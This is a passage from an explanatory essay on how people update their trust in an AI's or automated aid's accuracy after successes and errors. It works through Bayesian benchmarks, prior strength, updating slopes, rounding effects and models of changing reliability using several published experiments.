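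Guo and Yang's model can represent a real bias towards errors because it lets an error add more to the record than a success does. They fitted it to 39 people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated drones, and for most of them errors received the larger weight. Even with equal weights, an error moves trust more than a success does whenever imagined and real successes outnumber failures. Giving errors more weight increases that asymmetry and also lowers trust in the long run. If an error counts 50 and a success 20, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time eventually settles at 62%, instead of the 80% it would reach with equal weights.

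Even this doesn't prove the 39 people were biased, because they were also rating trust. Someone who knows the drones are right 80% of the time but thinks that record deserves a trust rating of 62 would produce the same weights.

### Choosing or fitting the prior strength

Judging how far a belief should move therefore requires a value for n0. The simplest option is for the researcher to choose one. Biswas and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 for participants whose own prior strength they couldn't establish. If a user starts at 80% and sees one error, the correct belief is 67%, 73% or 76%, respectively. A user who says 70% has therefore underreacted if n0 is 5, but overreacted if it is 10 or 20.

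A chosen value is easier to defend if the experiment gives participants a reason to hold it. A researcher could show everyone 20 of the AI's earlier answers, 16 of them correct, and then treat 20 as a reasonable minimum for n0. Telling people only that the AI has been 80% accurate in the past isn't enough, because it suggests a value for m but doesn't indicate how much evidence supports that value.

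The researcher can instead fit n0 to the data by choosing the value that best matches a person's reported beliefs. This works well for predicting what people will say next, but it can hide the overreaction or underreaction that the benchmark is meant to detect. Suppose a user's starting belief of 80% deserves a prior strength of 7, but the user counts each answer as half an answer. After one error, the user's belief falls to 74.7% when it should fall to 70%. An ideal observer with a prior strength of 14 would also go to 74.7%, and would match this user after every later answer. The fitted value would therefore be 14, and the researcher would miss the underreaction.

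The algebra is short. Biswas and colleagues include a model in which a person multiplies all the evidence by a weight λ, where 1 is correct and anything lower is underreaction:

belief = (n0 × m + λ × c) / (n0 + λ × (c + f))

Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives the ordinary formula with a prior strength of n0/λ. We therefore can't tell from reported beliefs alone whether someone underweights evidence or was surer to begin with. Overreaction likewise looks the same as a prior strength that is too low.

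Fitting can still show that a person's beliefs don't follow the formula at any prior strength. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 240 people who classified ships with an automated aid and, after each ship, estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. They fitted the counting formula and seven alternatives to each person separately. Among the people for whom one model clearly fitted best, that model was the counting formula for 0% to 9%, depending on the condition. One reason is that many participants gave recent outcomes extra weight, which the formula can't do. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, so the extra weight wasn't necessarily a mistake.

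A good fit doesn't prove that a person is rational either. Guo and Yang describe the people whose trust their model predicted well as Bayesian rational decision makers. But the model has separate weights for errors and successes, so it could also fit someone who counts every error twice.

### Asking for the prior strength

The remaining option is to ask people how they would react to an outcome, since they can't easily say how many imagined observations their belief is worth. The statistician I. J. Good called this the device of imaginary results. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (1988) applied it to beta distributions and found in simulations that it seemed less sensitive to errors in people's answers than an existing method.

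Biswas and colleagues asked participants for three figures: the chance that the AI would get the next question right, and what they would put that chance at after one imagined correct answer and after one imagined wrong one. Suppose the replies are 80%, 82.5% and 70%. The formula makes the gap between the two imagined beliefs equal to 1/(n0 + 1), so:

n0 = 1 / (0.825 − 0.70) − 1 = 7

Either imagined belief would have been enough on its own. The ten-point fall gives 0.8/0.1 − 1 = 7, and the 2.5-point rise gives 0.2/0.025 − 1 = 7. Having both lets the researcher check whether the replies are consistent.

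A person's replies often won't fit a single prior strength, n0. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the AI's next answer will be right, and says this would rise to 85% after a correct answer and fall to 70% after an error. The rise implies a prior strength of 3 and the fall implies 7. Changing the shape of the prior can't reconcile these replies, because the expected change in confidence should be zero, and this person expects to be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points more confident after the next answer. Any n0 a researcher assigns to them is therefore a compromise between contradictory replies.

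Other replies fail more obviously. A person may say that an error would raise their belief, which is impossible under the formula, though it could make sense if they expect someone to fix the fault. Or they may say that neither outcome would change their belief, which implies an infinite prior strength and means the ideal observer can't learn anything. Biswas and colleagues' experiment produced 720 sets of replies, three from each participant. In the main version of the reanalysis, 440 sets gave a usable prior strength, 216 received the substitute value of 10, and 64 received no value.

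Some contradictions probably come from rounding. A user whose true prior strength is 7 should answer 82.5% after an imagined success. Rounding down to 82% implies a prior strength of 9, and rounding up to 83% implies 5.7. When the starting belief is high, rounding affects the reply about an error much less, because an error changes the belief more. Answering 69.5% or 70.5% instead of 70% would imply a prior strength of 6.6 or 7.4. Rounding to the nearest five distorts the estimates more. A user with a prior strength of 19 should say 81% after a success and 76% after an error, but would round these to 80% and 75%. The error reply then implies a prior strength of 15, while the success reply implies an infinite one, meaning that no outcome would change the user's belief.

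Even when people's replies are perfectly consistent, asking them for the prior strength, n0, changes what the experiment tests. The researcher then compares a person's reaction with what that person said they would do, whereas researchers who choose n0 themselves compare it with what they think was reasonable.

Suppose a user says that one error would lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80% to 40%, and one success would raise it to 90%. These answers are consistent and imply a prior strength of 1. If the AI then makes an error and the user's estimate drops to 40%, the test finds that they reacted perfectly. That may be fair if they had never used the AI before. But if they had already seen it answer 40 of 50 questions correctly, a 40-point drop would be far too large, and they would still pass because the same overreaction shaped their forecast. People who overreact will therefore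 look rational if they predict their overreaction correctly, and people who react sensibly can fail if they predicted a different reaction.

That makes an elicited benchmark better at detecting inconsistency than overreaction. It is still demanding over several answers, because the forecast about one answer determines the correct response to all the later ones. For a user at 80% with a prior strength of 7, three errors in a row should lower the belief to 70%, then 62%, then 56%. Each fall is smaller than the last because the record keeps growing. Someone who correctly predicts a ten-point fall and then lowers their belief by ten points after every error will match the benchmark after the first error and overreact from the second onwards.

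## Measured underreaction and what an average slope hides

The experiment that supplied these elicited priors also tested whether people react to an AI's answers as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. On average they reacted about half as strongly, but this average covers thousands of reports and could result from quite different kinds of behaviour.

### The experiment and its result

Biswas and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. From 293 submissions they excluded 18 people who failed comprehension checks and 35 who broke the rules, some by trying to get the solutions through the study's software. The remaining 240 each worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning questions and ten questions about pictures, so the data cover 7,200 AI answers. The researchers varied the order so that each type of question came first,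 second and third equally often.

The AI was a script that got 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions right, with errors placed at random among the ten questions in each task. Before each task, participants gave the estimates used to set the benchmark's starting belief and prior strength, so the starting belief already includes any expectations carried over from the previous task. After each question, they saw the AI's answer next to the correct one, even if they had answered the question themselves, and gave a new estimate. If they had seen the AI's answers only when they used it, those who distrusted it would have had less evidence to react to.

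The researchers had predicted underreaction before collecting the data, and they found it under every rule they tried for setting the prior strength:

| Rule for the prior strength, n0 | Changes in belief analysed | Updating slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own replies, strict quality checks | 3,430 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Participants' own replies, lenient checks | 5,670 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
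| Own replies where usable, otherwise 5 | 6,560 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Own replies where usable, otherwise 10 | 6,560 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Own replies where usable, otherwise 20 | 6,560 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

A slope of 1 would match the ideal observer. The strict estimate is 0.52 with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a range of about 0.40 to 0.64, so chance can't explain the shortfall. But the strict rule keeps only 343 of the 720 sets of ten answers, so the estimate describes fewer than half of them.

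Because the prior strengths come from participants' forecasts, a slope of 0.5 could mean that they learned too slowly or that they overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

### How the slope is calculated

For every answer, the researchers took the change in the participant's estimate and the change that the ideal observer would have made. They then fitted one straight line to all the pairs:

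change in estimate = slope × benchmark step

The benchmark step comes from the counting formula:

benchmark step = (outcome − observer's belief) / (n0 + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far in that task, including this one.

The belief in this formula is the observer's, which starts from the participant's first estimate and then follows Bayes' rule, so after a few answers it can be far from the participant's latest estimate. Suppose a user starts at 80% with a prior strength of 7 and doesn't budge through five errors in a row. The observer is by then at 47%, and a sixth error lowers its belief by 3.6 points, which the regression uses as the correct reaction. Starting from the user's own 80%, the formula would give 6.2 points. If the sixth error finally made the user take all six into account, they would drop 37 points,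 to the observer's 43%. The regression would count this as a tenfold overreaction, even though it brings the user to the right estimate.

The slope is therefore a poor guide to delayed reactions. It measures whether people's estimates move with the observer's after each answer. Someone who reacts late fails to match the observer twice, first by not moving when the observer does and then by moving after the observer already has.

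Before fitting the line, Biswas and colleagues also centred the data. Within each person's ten answers on a task, they subtracted the average change from each change in the person's estimate, and did the same with the benchmark steps. They did this to remove baseline differences between people and tasks, and it keeps drifts unrelated to the AI's answers from affecting the slope. But it also removes drifts that matter. A user might make the correct change after every answer but also lower their estimate by a further two points each time, whether the AI was right or wrong. After ten answers, the estimate would be 20 points too low, but centring removes this constant loss, so the slope would be exactly 1.

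Centring leaves only the difference between how people react to right answers and how they react to wrong ones. A slope of about 0.5 means that this difference was about half as large as it should have been.

### Errors and successes in one number

A slope of this kind can miss an overreaction to errors entirely. Take a user who reacts 1.2 times as strongly as they should to errors and only 0.2 times as strongly as they should to successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the correct steps stay the same size throughout, instead of shrinking as the record grows. With a prior strength of 7, the numbers are these:

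| Belief | Correct rise after a success | Actual rise | Correct fall after an error | Actual fall | Centred slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 12.5 / 12.5 = 1 |
| 30% | 8.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 6.25 / 12.5 = 0.5 |

When there are only two sizes of step, the line passes through two points, so its slope is the actual rise plus the actual fall, divided by the correct rise plus the correct fall. At 80%, the slope is 1, so the user appears to update perfectly. But if the AI now gets eight answers right and two wrong, as the user expected, their estimate drops by 20 points (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 12) when it should end where it began. The slope for that record would still be 1 without the centring.

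At 30% the same user, with the same two faults, gets a slope of 0.5 and looks like someone who underreacts to everything. The reason is that the slope is a weighted average of the two reactions, and the weights depend on the belief:

slope = m × reaction to errors + (1 − m) × reaction to successes

where m is the belief and a reaction of 1 is correct. A person who thinks highly of an AI gets a slope that mostly reflects how they treat its errors. For a person who thinks little of it, the slope mostly reflects how they treat its successes.

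By the same formula, if people with a slope of 0.5 don't lower their estimates after successes, their reaction to errors is at most 0.5/m times the ideal observer's. That limit is 0.63 at a belief of 80% and exactly 1 at 50%, so those who think the AI is usually right must be underreacting to its errors. Overreaction is possible only at beliefs below 50%. At 30%, someone with a slope of 0.5 could be reacting to errors 1.67 times as strongly as the ideal observer and ignoring successes altogether. Such low beliefs would have been most reasonable in the grammar task, where the AI was wrong seven times out of ten.

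Separate slopes for errors and successes would settle this, but neither the original paper nor the later reanalysis of its data reports them. Slopes for each task would also help. Biswas and colleagues say they estimated these and found the same overall pattern, but the published paper doesn't include them. Its discussion suggests that users may underreact to both successes and failures. That may well be true, but a slope that pools the two can't show it.

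The reanalysis contains some indirect evidence. Participants were more likely to change their estimate after an error than after a correct answer, even when the two outcomes were equally far from what they expected. The odds of a change after a correct answer were 0.88 times the odds after an error. Biswas and colleagues offer several explanations. People may be more sensitive to failures, but those with high estimates also have little room to raise them, and some may report too coarsely for a small rise to show. The figure also measures only whether an estimate changed, so it can't show whether the change was too large.

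### Noise in the prior strength

The calculation so far treats each person's prior strength as known, but the researcher estimates it from two replies about imagined answers. Any error in those replies carries over into the benchmark steps, and such errors usually pull a slope towards zero.

Suppose two people both have a prior strength of 7 and both update perfectly. Each person's replies about an imagined success and an imagined failure should be 12.5 points apart. One person carelessly gives replies that are 25 points apart, which implies a prior strength of 3. The other gives replies that are 6.25 points apart, which implies 15. The first person's benchmark is then twice as responsive as it should be, and the second person's is half as responsive. If we again keep the step sizes fixed, the first person gets a slope of 0.5 and the second a slope of 2.

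One might expect the two mistakes to cancel out, or even to push the combined slope above 1. They don't, because a regression gives each person a weight that grows with the square of their benchmark steps. The first person's steps are four times as large as the second's, so that person counts 16 times as much:

slope = (25 × 12.5 + 6.25 × 12.5) / (25² + 6.25²) = 0.59

Two ideal observers thus produce a slope of 0.59, not far above the one in the experiment, purely because their replies were noisy.

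The same weighting affects the results even when the replies are accurate. On the first answer of a task, someone with a prior strength of 1 has a benchmark step five times as large as someone with a prior strength of 9 who starts from the same belief, and so counts 25 times as much. The average slope therefore mostly describes people who said they would be easily swayed. Individual slopes can also be absurd, because when someone's replies imply an enormous prior strength, their benchmark hardly moves and an ordinary change in their estimate looks like a huge overreaction. Most of the individual slopes Biswas and colleagues plot are below 1, but under the lenient rule the histogram stretches past 20.

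It is hard to say how much of the measured underreaction comes from such noise. The slope was highest under the strictest quality checks, as one would expect if bad replies were lowering it, but the difference between 0.52 and 0.47 is well within the margin of error. Replacing unusable replies with 5, 10 or 20 barely changed the result, which shows that the choice of substitute doesn't drive the result but can't rule out noise in the replies themselves. A substitute value of 20 makes the benchmark steps so small that the people assigned it hardly affect the slope. The slope then depends almost entirely on everyone else, whose prior strengths still come from their own replies.

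### Reports that did not move

In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues returned to the same data to measure how often people changed their estimates at all. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate was exactly the same before and after an answer. Only 23.6% of estimates moved by five points or more.

They then recalculated the slope on smaller and smaller parts of the data, using 10 as the substitute prior strength:

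| Data included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the sets of ten best described as flat | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only sets with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only estimates that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The last row includes only estimates that moved, so the data were selected by the same outcome the row measures. Dropping thousands of zeros was bound to raise the slope, whatever people were thinking. The researchers therefore warn against concluding from this row that people update almost perfectly when they do update, and that the only problem is how often they don't.

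Dropping reports that didn't change can make a slow learner look ideal. Suppose the ideal observer's belief falls by four points after each of two errors, while a user's private belief falls by only two points each time. The user doesn't change their stated estimate until it is four points away from their private belief, so they leave it alone after the first error and lower it by four points after the second. Over both errors, the estimate falls by four points instead of eight, which correctly shows that the user learns at half the ideal rate. But if we drop the first report, we are left with only the second, where the estimate and the observer's belief both fell by four points, and the user appears to learn at the ideal rate.

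The reanalysis shows the effect of this kind of selection. Among estimates that changed, those that followed a correct answer were about 19 points higher than those that followed an error, given the same estimate beforehand. When Biswas and colleagues counted only changes of at least five points, the difference grew to 23. This increase came only from the stricter threshold, since the participants and their learning were the same in both calculations.

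Under the counting formula, an ideal observer's belief is higher after a success than after an error by 1/(n0 + t). With a prior strength of 7, that gap is 12.5 points at the first answer and about 6 at the tenth. The gap among the estimates that moved was considerably larger. Counting the unmoved estimates as zeros shrinks it to roughly 6 points, the average over ten answers for an observer with a prior strength of about 11. A prior that strong is not absurd for an unfamiliar AI. The verdict that people moved half as far as they should depends on the weaker priors implied by their own replies, especially the weakest, which dominate the regression.

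The original slope is still correct. On average, people's stated estimates responded to the AI's answers about half as much as the benchmark requires. The reanalysis doesn't retract this result, and describes the new figures as a decomposition of it. They show that people usually left their estimates unchanged and occasionally made large changes, rather than making every update a little too small.

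### Why an estimate might stay put

Some of the flat reports made good sense. An estimate was more likely to change when the answer was surprising. In the reanalysis, at an estimate of 80%, the odds of a change were about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a success. Changes were also a little more common early in a task, at 36% to 37% on the first three answers and 29% to 33% after that. An ideal observer's updates are larger after surprising outcomes and shrink as the record grows, so anyone who updated this way but ignored very small changes would show both patterns.

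Rounding can flatten a person's reports completely even if they are learning. Suppose an ideal observer with a prior strength of 19 starts the picture task at 80% and sees nine right answers and one error, with the error somewhere among the first seven. Its belief stays between 76% and 85% throughout. A person who believed exactly the same but answered in multiples of ten would say "80%" eleven times in a row. Their slope would be zero, and their data would look the same as those of someone who had stopped paying attention. Over a long sequence, the effect of rounding tends to even out because the report eventually catches up with the belief in one large jump, but ten answers leave little time for that.

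Bland and Rosokha (2024), in *Rounding the (Non)Bayesian Curve*, examined data from seven earlier studies of belief updating and found frequent rounding, with 40% to 62% of the answers in each study being multiples of ten. They also split each study's participants into frequent and infrequent rounders and compared the estimated weights the two groups gave to evidence and prior beliefs. Eleven of the twenty comparisons showed a clear difference, and the frequent rounders had the lower estimate in all eleven. Simulations suggest that rounding itself partly explains this difference, though people who round may also be worse at updating. When Bland and Rosokha simulated perfect Bayesians who rounded to the nearest whole percent, the standard method could return a weight on new evidence as low as 0.29 instead of 1.

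They then ran their own experiment, in which 139 students watched balls drawn from urns. By the standard method, the students gave new evidence an estimated weight of 0.465, which looks like severe underreaction and happens to be close to the slope for AI answers. A second method treated each report as a range, so that "80%" could mean anything from 75% to 85% and "83%" anything from 82.5% to 83.5%. This raised the estimated weight to 0.919, which is statistically indistinguishable from the correct value of 1.

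Rounding does not necessarily also explain the AI result. Bland and Rosokha's method uses log odds, where the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 91% to 99%, so rounding near the ends of the scale greatly distorts the results. Biswas and colleagues analysed percentage points, where rounding has far less effect. Rounding also does not easily account for the participants who never changed their estimate in all 30 questions. The answers they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. Like the others, they started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, but they were still 30 points away at the end of each task, when the others had come within 21. Rounding to the nearest ten can move an estimate by at most five points. Some of these people may have held firmer priors, though the reanalysis gives reason for caution, because many of them had only the substitute value of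 10.

The way the experiment collected estimates may have added to the inertia. Participants entered them on a scale from 0 to 100 but didn't have to use it precisely. After each of the 30 questions, they reported their belief about the AI, their confidence in themselves and two trust ratings, 120 ratings in all. They received a base payment of £2.25 and a performance bonus of up to £3. Someone who thought their estimate should go from 70% to 72% had little reason to report the change. Biswas and colleagues say the possible causes include fatigue, settling for a good-enough answer, and too little incentive to report small changes. Their data can't separate these from a real failure to learn.

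In the urn experiments, paying for accurate estimates was associated with less underreaction, but payment can also distort reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a widely used payment scheme under which, in theory, people earn most by reporting exactly what they believe. Telling participants how the incentives worked made their reports less truthful, and the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. If someone who believes that an AI is right 95% of the time reported a lower figure for this reason, they would seem to underreact to its successes.

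### From the average to individuals

If most estimates stay the same and a few jump, a natural next step is to sort people into those who ignore the evidence, those who overreact to errors, and those who follow Bayes' rule. The reanalysis tried this by fitting 13 models to each set of ten estimates and recording which model fit best. Each model predicted the whole sequence from the starting belief and the AI's record.

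A flat model, in which the estimate never changes, was selected most often, for 233 of the 656 sets that could be classified (35.5%). A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news was second, with 171 (26.1%). The counting formula with no adjustments was selected for only 6. Selection rules of this kind penalise models with more adjustable parameters, which favours the flat model because it has none. But the counting formula also has none once the prior strength is given, so the penalty can't explain why it did so much worse.

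The 26.1% provides only limited evidence about how people react to errors, which the pooled slope couldn't show. An ideal observer closes the same share of the gap between its belief and the outcome whether the news is good or bad, so people whose estimates are better described by two different rates depart from the benchmark. But the model allows either rate to be the larger, so the percentage doesn't show whether these people respond more to good news or to bad. Ten estimates are also very few for telling such models apart.

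To find out how few, Biswas and colleagues simulated people whose type they knew, 25 for each model they tested, and checked how often the procedure identified the right one:

| Model that generated the data | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Estimate never changes | 60% |
| Changes only when the evidence is strong enough | 48% |
| Separate rates for good and bad news | 40% |
| Report partly sticks to the previous one | 16% |
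| Evidence underweighted by a constant factor | 8% |
| Evidence underweighted and older answers discounted | 4% |
| Evidence underweighted and reports rounded | 4% |

A simulated person who learned at two different rates received the wrong label more often than the right one. One who underweighted all evidence equally, which is the most literal reading of a slope of 0.5, was correctly identified in 2 of 25 cases. The researchers therefore use the labels to describe a set of estimates, not to diagnose the person who made them.

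The flat label seems to reflect something lasting about a person. Of the 240 participants, 125 received it in none of the three tasks and 42 in all three. Participants who were flat in both of the other tasks were flat in a given task 82% of the time, compared with 11% for those who were flat in neither. Either a stable habit of ignoring evidence or a stable habit of answering in round numbers would produce this pattern.

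Average slopes also hide individual differences outside research on AI. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) found that people in an experiment on financial decisions were close to Bayes' rule on average and did not treat good and bad news differently, but individuals varied widely around that average. For the people watching the AI, an average slope of 0.5 therefore does not show that each person updated half as much as an ideal observer would, and an average slope of 1 would not have shown that they were all ideal observers.

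## Whether the AI's reliability is assumed to stay fixed

The updating slope of 0.52 compares people with a static observer, who assumes, like the counting formula, that an AI's accuracy never changes. That assumption was true within each task of that experiment. By this standard, it is a mistake to give any extra weight to the latest answers, which is called recency. But if an AI may have changed, its latest answers are a better guide to its present accuracy than its old ones, so giving them extra weight is good reasoning.

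### One error after twenty successes

Suppose a user knows nothing about an AI and treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In the counting formula, this uniform prior counts as one imagined success and one imagined error. After 20 correct answers, the static observer's estimate is (1 + 20) / (2 + 20), or 95.5%. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate falls to (1 + 20) / (2 + 21), or 91.3%.

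Now suppose the user thinks there was a 10% chance that an update took effect just before that last answer and gave the AI a new accuracy, drawn at random from 0 to 100%. The calculation then takes five steps:

1. Before the answer, the estimate is a weighted average of the old AI's accuracy and the expected accuracy of a new one: 0.9 × 95.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.9%.
2. The old AI would make an error 4.5% of the time and a new one 50% of the time. The chance of "no update and an error" is 0.9 × 4.5% = 4.1%, and the chance of "an update and an error" is 0.1 × 50% = 5%.
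3. Once the user has seen the error, the probability of an update is 5 / (5 + 4.1) = 55%.
4. If there was no update, the estimated accuracy is 91.3%, as before. If there was one, the 20 successes are irrelevant, and the record consists of the two imagined answers and one real error, which gives 1/3.
5. The new estimate is 0.45 × 91.3% + 0.55 × 33.3% = 59.4%.

A user who drops from 90.9% to 59% has therefore reacted correctly. The static observer's estimate falls by only 4.2 points, so a researcher using the static benchmark would conclude that this user's fall was more than seven times too large. Even a small chance of an update makes a difference:

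| Chance of an update | Estimate before the error | Chance of an update, given the error | Estimate after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 10% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 93.2% | 37% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 55% | 59.4% |

These large falls depend on the assumption that an update could make the AI very inaccurate. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of an update, and that it could only have lowered the AI's accuracy to 85%, the estimate falls from 94.4% to 89.6%. That fall is hardly larger than the static observer's.

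An observer who expects change also reacts strongly to what comes next. Suppose the user's estimate is 59% and the AI cannot be updated again. Another error should lower the estimate to 31%, while a correct answer should raise it to 79%. The static observer would be at 87.5% after the error or 91.7% after the correct answer. If the AI may just have changed, it is exactly right for someone's confidence to drop sharply after one error and largely recover after one success, even though this can look erratic.

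The two observers also disagree about what a long good record means. After 200 correct answers, an error moves the static observer only from 99.5% to 99.0%. With a 10% chance of a random update just before the error, the correct estimate is 39%, much lower than it was after only 20 successes. The better the old AI's record, the less likely it is that the old AI made the error, so the more likely it is that something has changed. (A user who doesn't know how often updates happen should also take 200 uneventful answers as a sign that they are rare, which makes the fall smaller.)

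The expected rate of change creates the same difficulty as the strength of the prior. A researcher who doesn't know how fast a person expected the AI's reliability to change, or had reason to expect it to, can't say whether a sharp fall in trust after one error was too large.

### Learning rules that forget

Psychologists often describe learning with the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

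new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 80% falls to 72% after an error and rises to 82% after a success. The latest answer has 10% of the weight in the new estimate, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The last seven answers have just over half of the weight.

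The static observer follows the same equation, except that the learning rate is 1/(n0 + t), where t is the number of answers so far. With a uniform prior, the rate is 1/3 for the first answer and 1/23 for the twenty-first. By contrast, someone who follows the delta rule never becomes more certain, so with α at 0.1 they react as strongly to the thousandth answer as to the first.

A constant learning rate is close to ideal if the AI's accuracy keeps drifting by small amounts, because old answers then go out of date at a steady pace. If accuracy is fixed, a constant rate prevents the estimate from ever settling. If accuracy changes rarely but suddenly, the ideal learning rate has to vary. In the example with a 10% chance of an update, the twenty-first answer is an error, and the observer should move their estimate 35% of the way toward that outcome. The error leaves them unsure whether the AI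 has been updated, so they should move the estimate 48% of the way after the next answer. The static observer moves it about 4% of the way both times.

The two-speed delta rule, which psychologists call the "two-kernel" rule, is a simple way to vary the learning rate. It keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then reports the fast one. Suppose the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, the threshold is 31 points, and both estimates start at 90%:

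| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| A second error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Then a success | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

This person barely reacts to one error, loses faith after two, and regains nearly all of it after one success. That recovery is hard to justify, because in the worked example an observer who had fallen to 31% after two errors should rise only to 53% after a success. The rule takes little effort to apply, but it can be a poor approximation to an observer who expects sudden change.

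A change-point model comes closer to the ideal observer's reasoning. In the version by the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold. They then use Bayes' rule to test whether the accuracy changed earlier. If they conclude that it did, they discard the observations from before the change and apply the counting formula to the rest. If not, they reconsider the last change they had detected and may decide that it never happened.

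The ideal observer averages over both possibilities instead of committing to one. After the error in the worked example, an update is 55% likely, and the ideal estimate is 59%. A person who has to decide whether there was an update will say 33% if they decide there was one and 91% if they decide there wasn't. The change-point model also predicts long flat stretches with occasional jumps, like many of the sequences that Biswas and colleagues recorded.

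### Classifying ships with an aid that changes

Strickland and colleagues analysed ship-classification data from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The experimenters recruited 260 students at the University of Western Australia and excluded 20 who did not seem to take the rating task seriously, for instance because they left the slider at its default for more than half of their answers.

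The remaining 240 participants sorted vessels on a map into six types. For each vessel, they chose a type, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and used a slider to estimate the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. The slider went back to 50% every time. This reset may have pulled estimates towards the middle, but it meant that people couldn't save effort by leaving the slider at their last estimate, as they could in some earlier studies. Forsgren and colleagues have argued that the temptation to do so can make gradual learning look like a series of jumps.

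On average, the students' estimates followed the aid's reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The aid's most recent answer also had a large effect on them. For 83% of students, one of Strickland and colleagues' eight models was clearly the best. The last three columns of the table give percentages of those students:

| Condition | Aid's reliability | Static observer | Never updates | Two-speed delta rule |
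|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 | 3% | 21% | 42% |
| Low | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 0% | 30% | 37% |
| Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 0% | 7% | 37% |
| Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Constant | 75% for 160 | 4% | 13% | 26% |
| Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 9% | 4% | 17% |
| Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0% | 26% | 48% |
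| Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0% | 47% | 21% |

A condition had only about 25 classifiable students on average, so the static observer's 4% in the constant condition is a single person. The share who never updated ranged from 4% to 47%. (The paper's text puts the lower end at 7%, but its table lists 4% for the large drop.)

When the researchers combined the scores of all students in each condition, the two-speed delta rule came first in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the other, and would have come first without one student who answered unusually. The average slow learning rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, and the average fast rate was between 0.11 and 0.44. An ordinary delta rule did fairly well but couldn't match both the strong effect of the latest answer and the slow tracking of long-run reliability.

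No single model described most people. In every condition except the medium drop, the two delta rules together were the best fit for fewer than 60% of the classifiable students. The change-point model was the best fit for 37% in the start-high condition, and these students hardly reacted to the latest answer. Others were best fit by a model in which people base each estimate on one remembered answer, usually a recent one.

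### Why a bad fit doesn't make people irrational

Reliability changed in seven of the eight conditions, so giving more weight to recent outcomes could bring students closer to the truth than the static observer. By the end of the large drop, for example, the aid had been right on 36 of the first 40 ships and 12 of the next 40. A static observer with a uniform prior would put its reliability at 60%, when it was 30%. A student who said 35% would have been much closer to the truth but would count as overreacting under the static benchmark.

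The students who never updated aren't necessarily irrational either. They made up nearly half of the classifiable students in the small-drop condition. The experimenters had told them that the aid's historical record was 90%. If they treated this as equivalent to 200 past answers, the static observer's estimate at the end of the drop would be 87%, and anyone who rounded to the nearest ten would report no change. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of these students may not have been trying.

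The constant condition is a better place to look for mistakes, because giving recent answers more weight couldn't improve anyone's accuracy there. The aid was right 75% of the time throughout, but students still reacted to its latest answers. Their average fast learning rate was 0.44, as high as in any condition where reliability shifted. They didn't know that reliability was constant, so giving recent answers some extra weight was reasonable at first. But after a hundred or more answers without a clear shift, an ideal observer who was learning how often the aid's reliability changed would have reacted less to each new answer. Learning rates also generally differed little between conditions. This suggests that people don't adjust enough to how changeable an aid's reliability is, but it doesn't prove it, because the number of students was small and the models describe their behavior only roughly.

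The design also made it unhelpful to react to the aid's most recent answer, because the experimenters fixed the number of correct answers in each block. In the first experiment's 75% phase, for example, the aid was right on exactly six of every eight ships. If it got the first ship in a block wrong, its chance of getting the next one right was 6/7, or 86%. If it got the first ship right, the chance was only 5/7, or 71%. Students who lowered their estimate after an error were therefore adjusting in the wrong direction for the next ship, but this was a quirk of the experiment that they couldn't reasonably have been expected to work out.

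None of the eight models is a full ideal observer who expects change, so the comparison can't show how much people should have favored recent evidence. To find out, an experimenter has to tell people how likely a change is.

### When people know the chance of a change

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, did this with coloured balls. Each round started with a mostly red urn, and before every draw there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The screen always showed participants the contents of both urns (split 60–40, 75–25 or 90–10) and the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%). In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 rounds of ten balls and, after every ball, estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The researchers calculated each correct change from the participant's own previous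 estimate, so someone who had reacted too little earlier was allowed to catch up.

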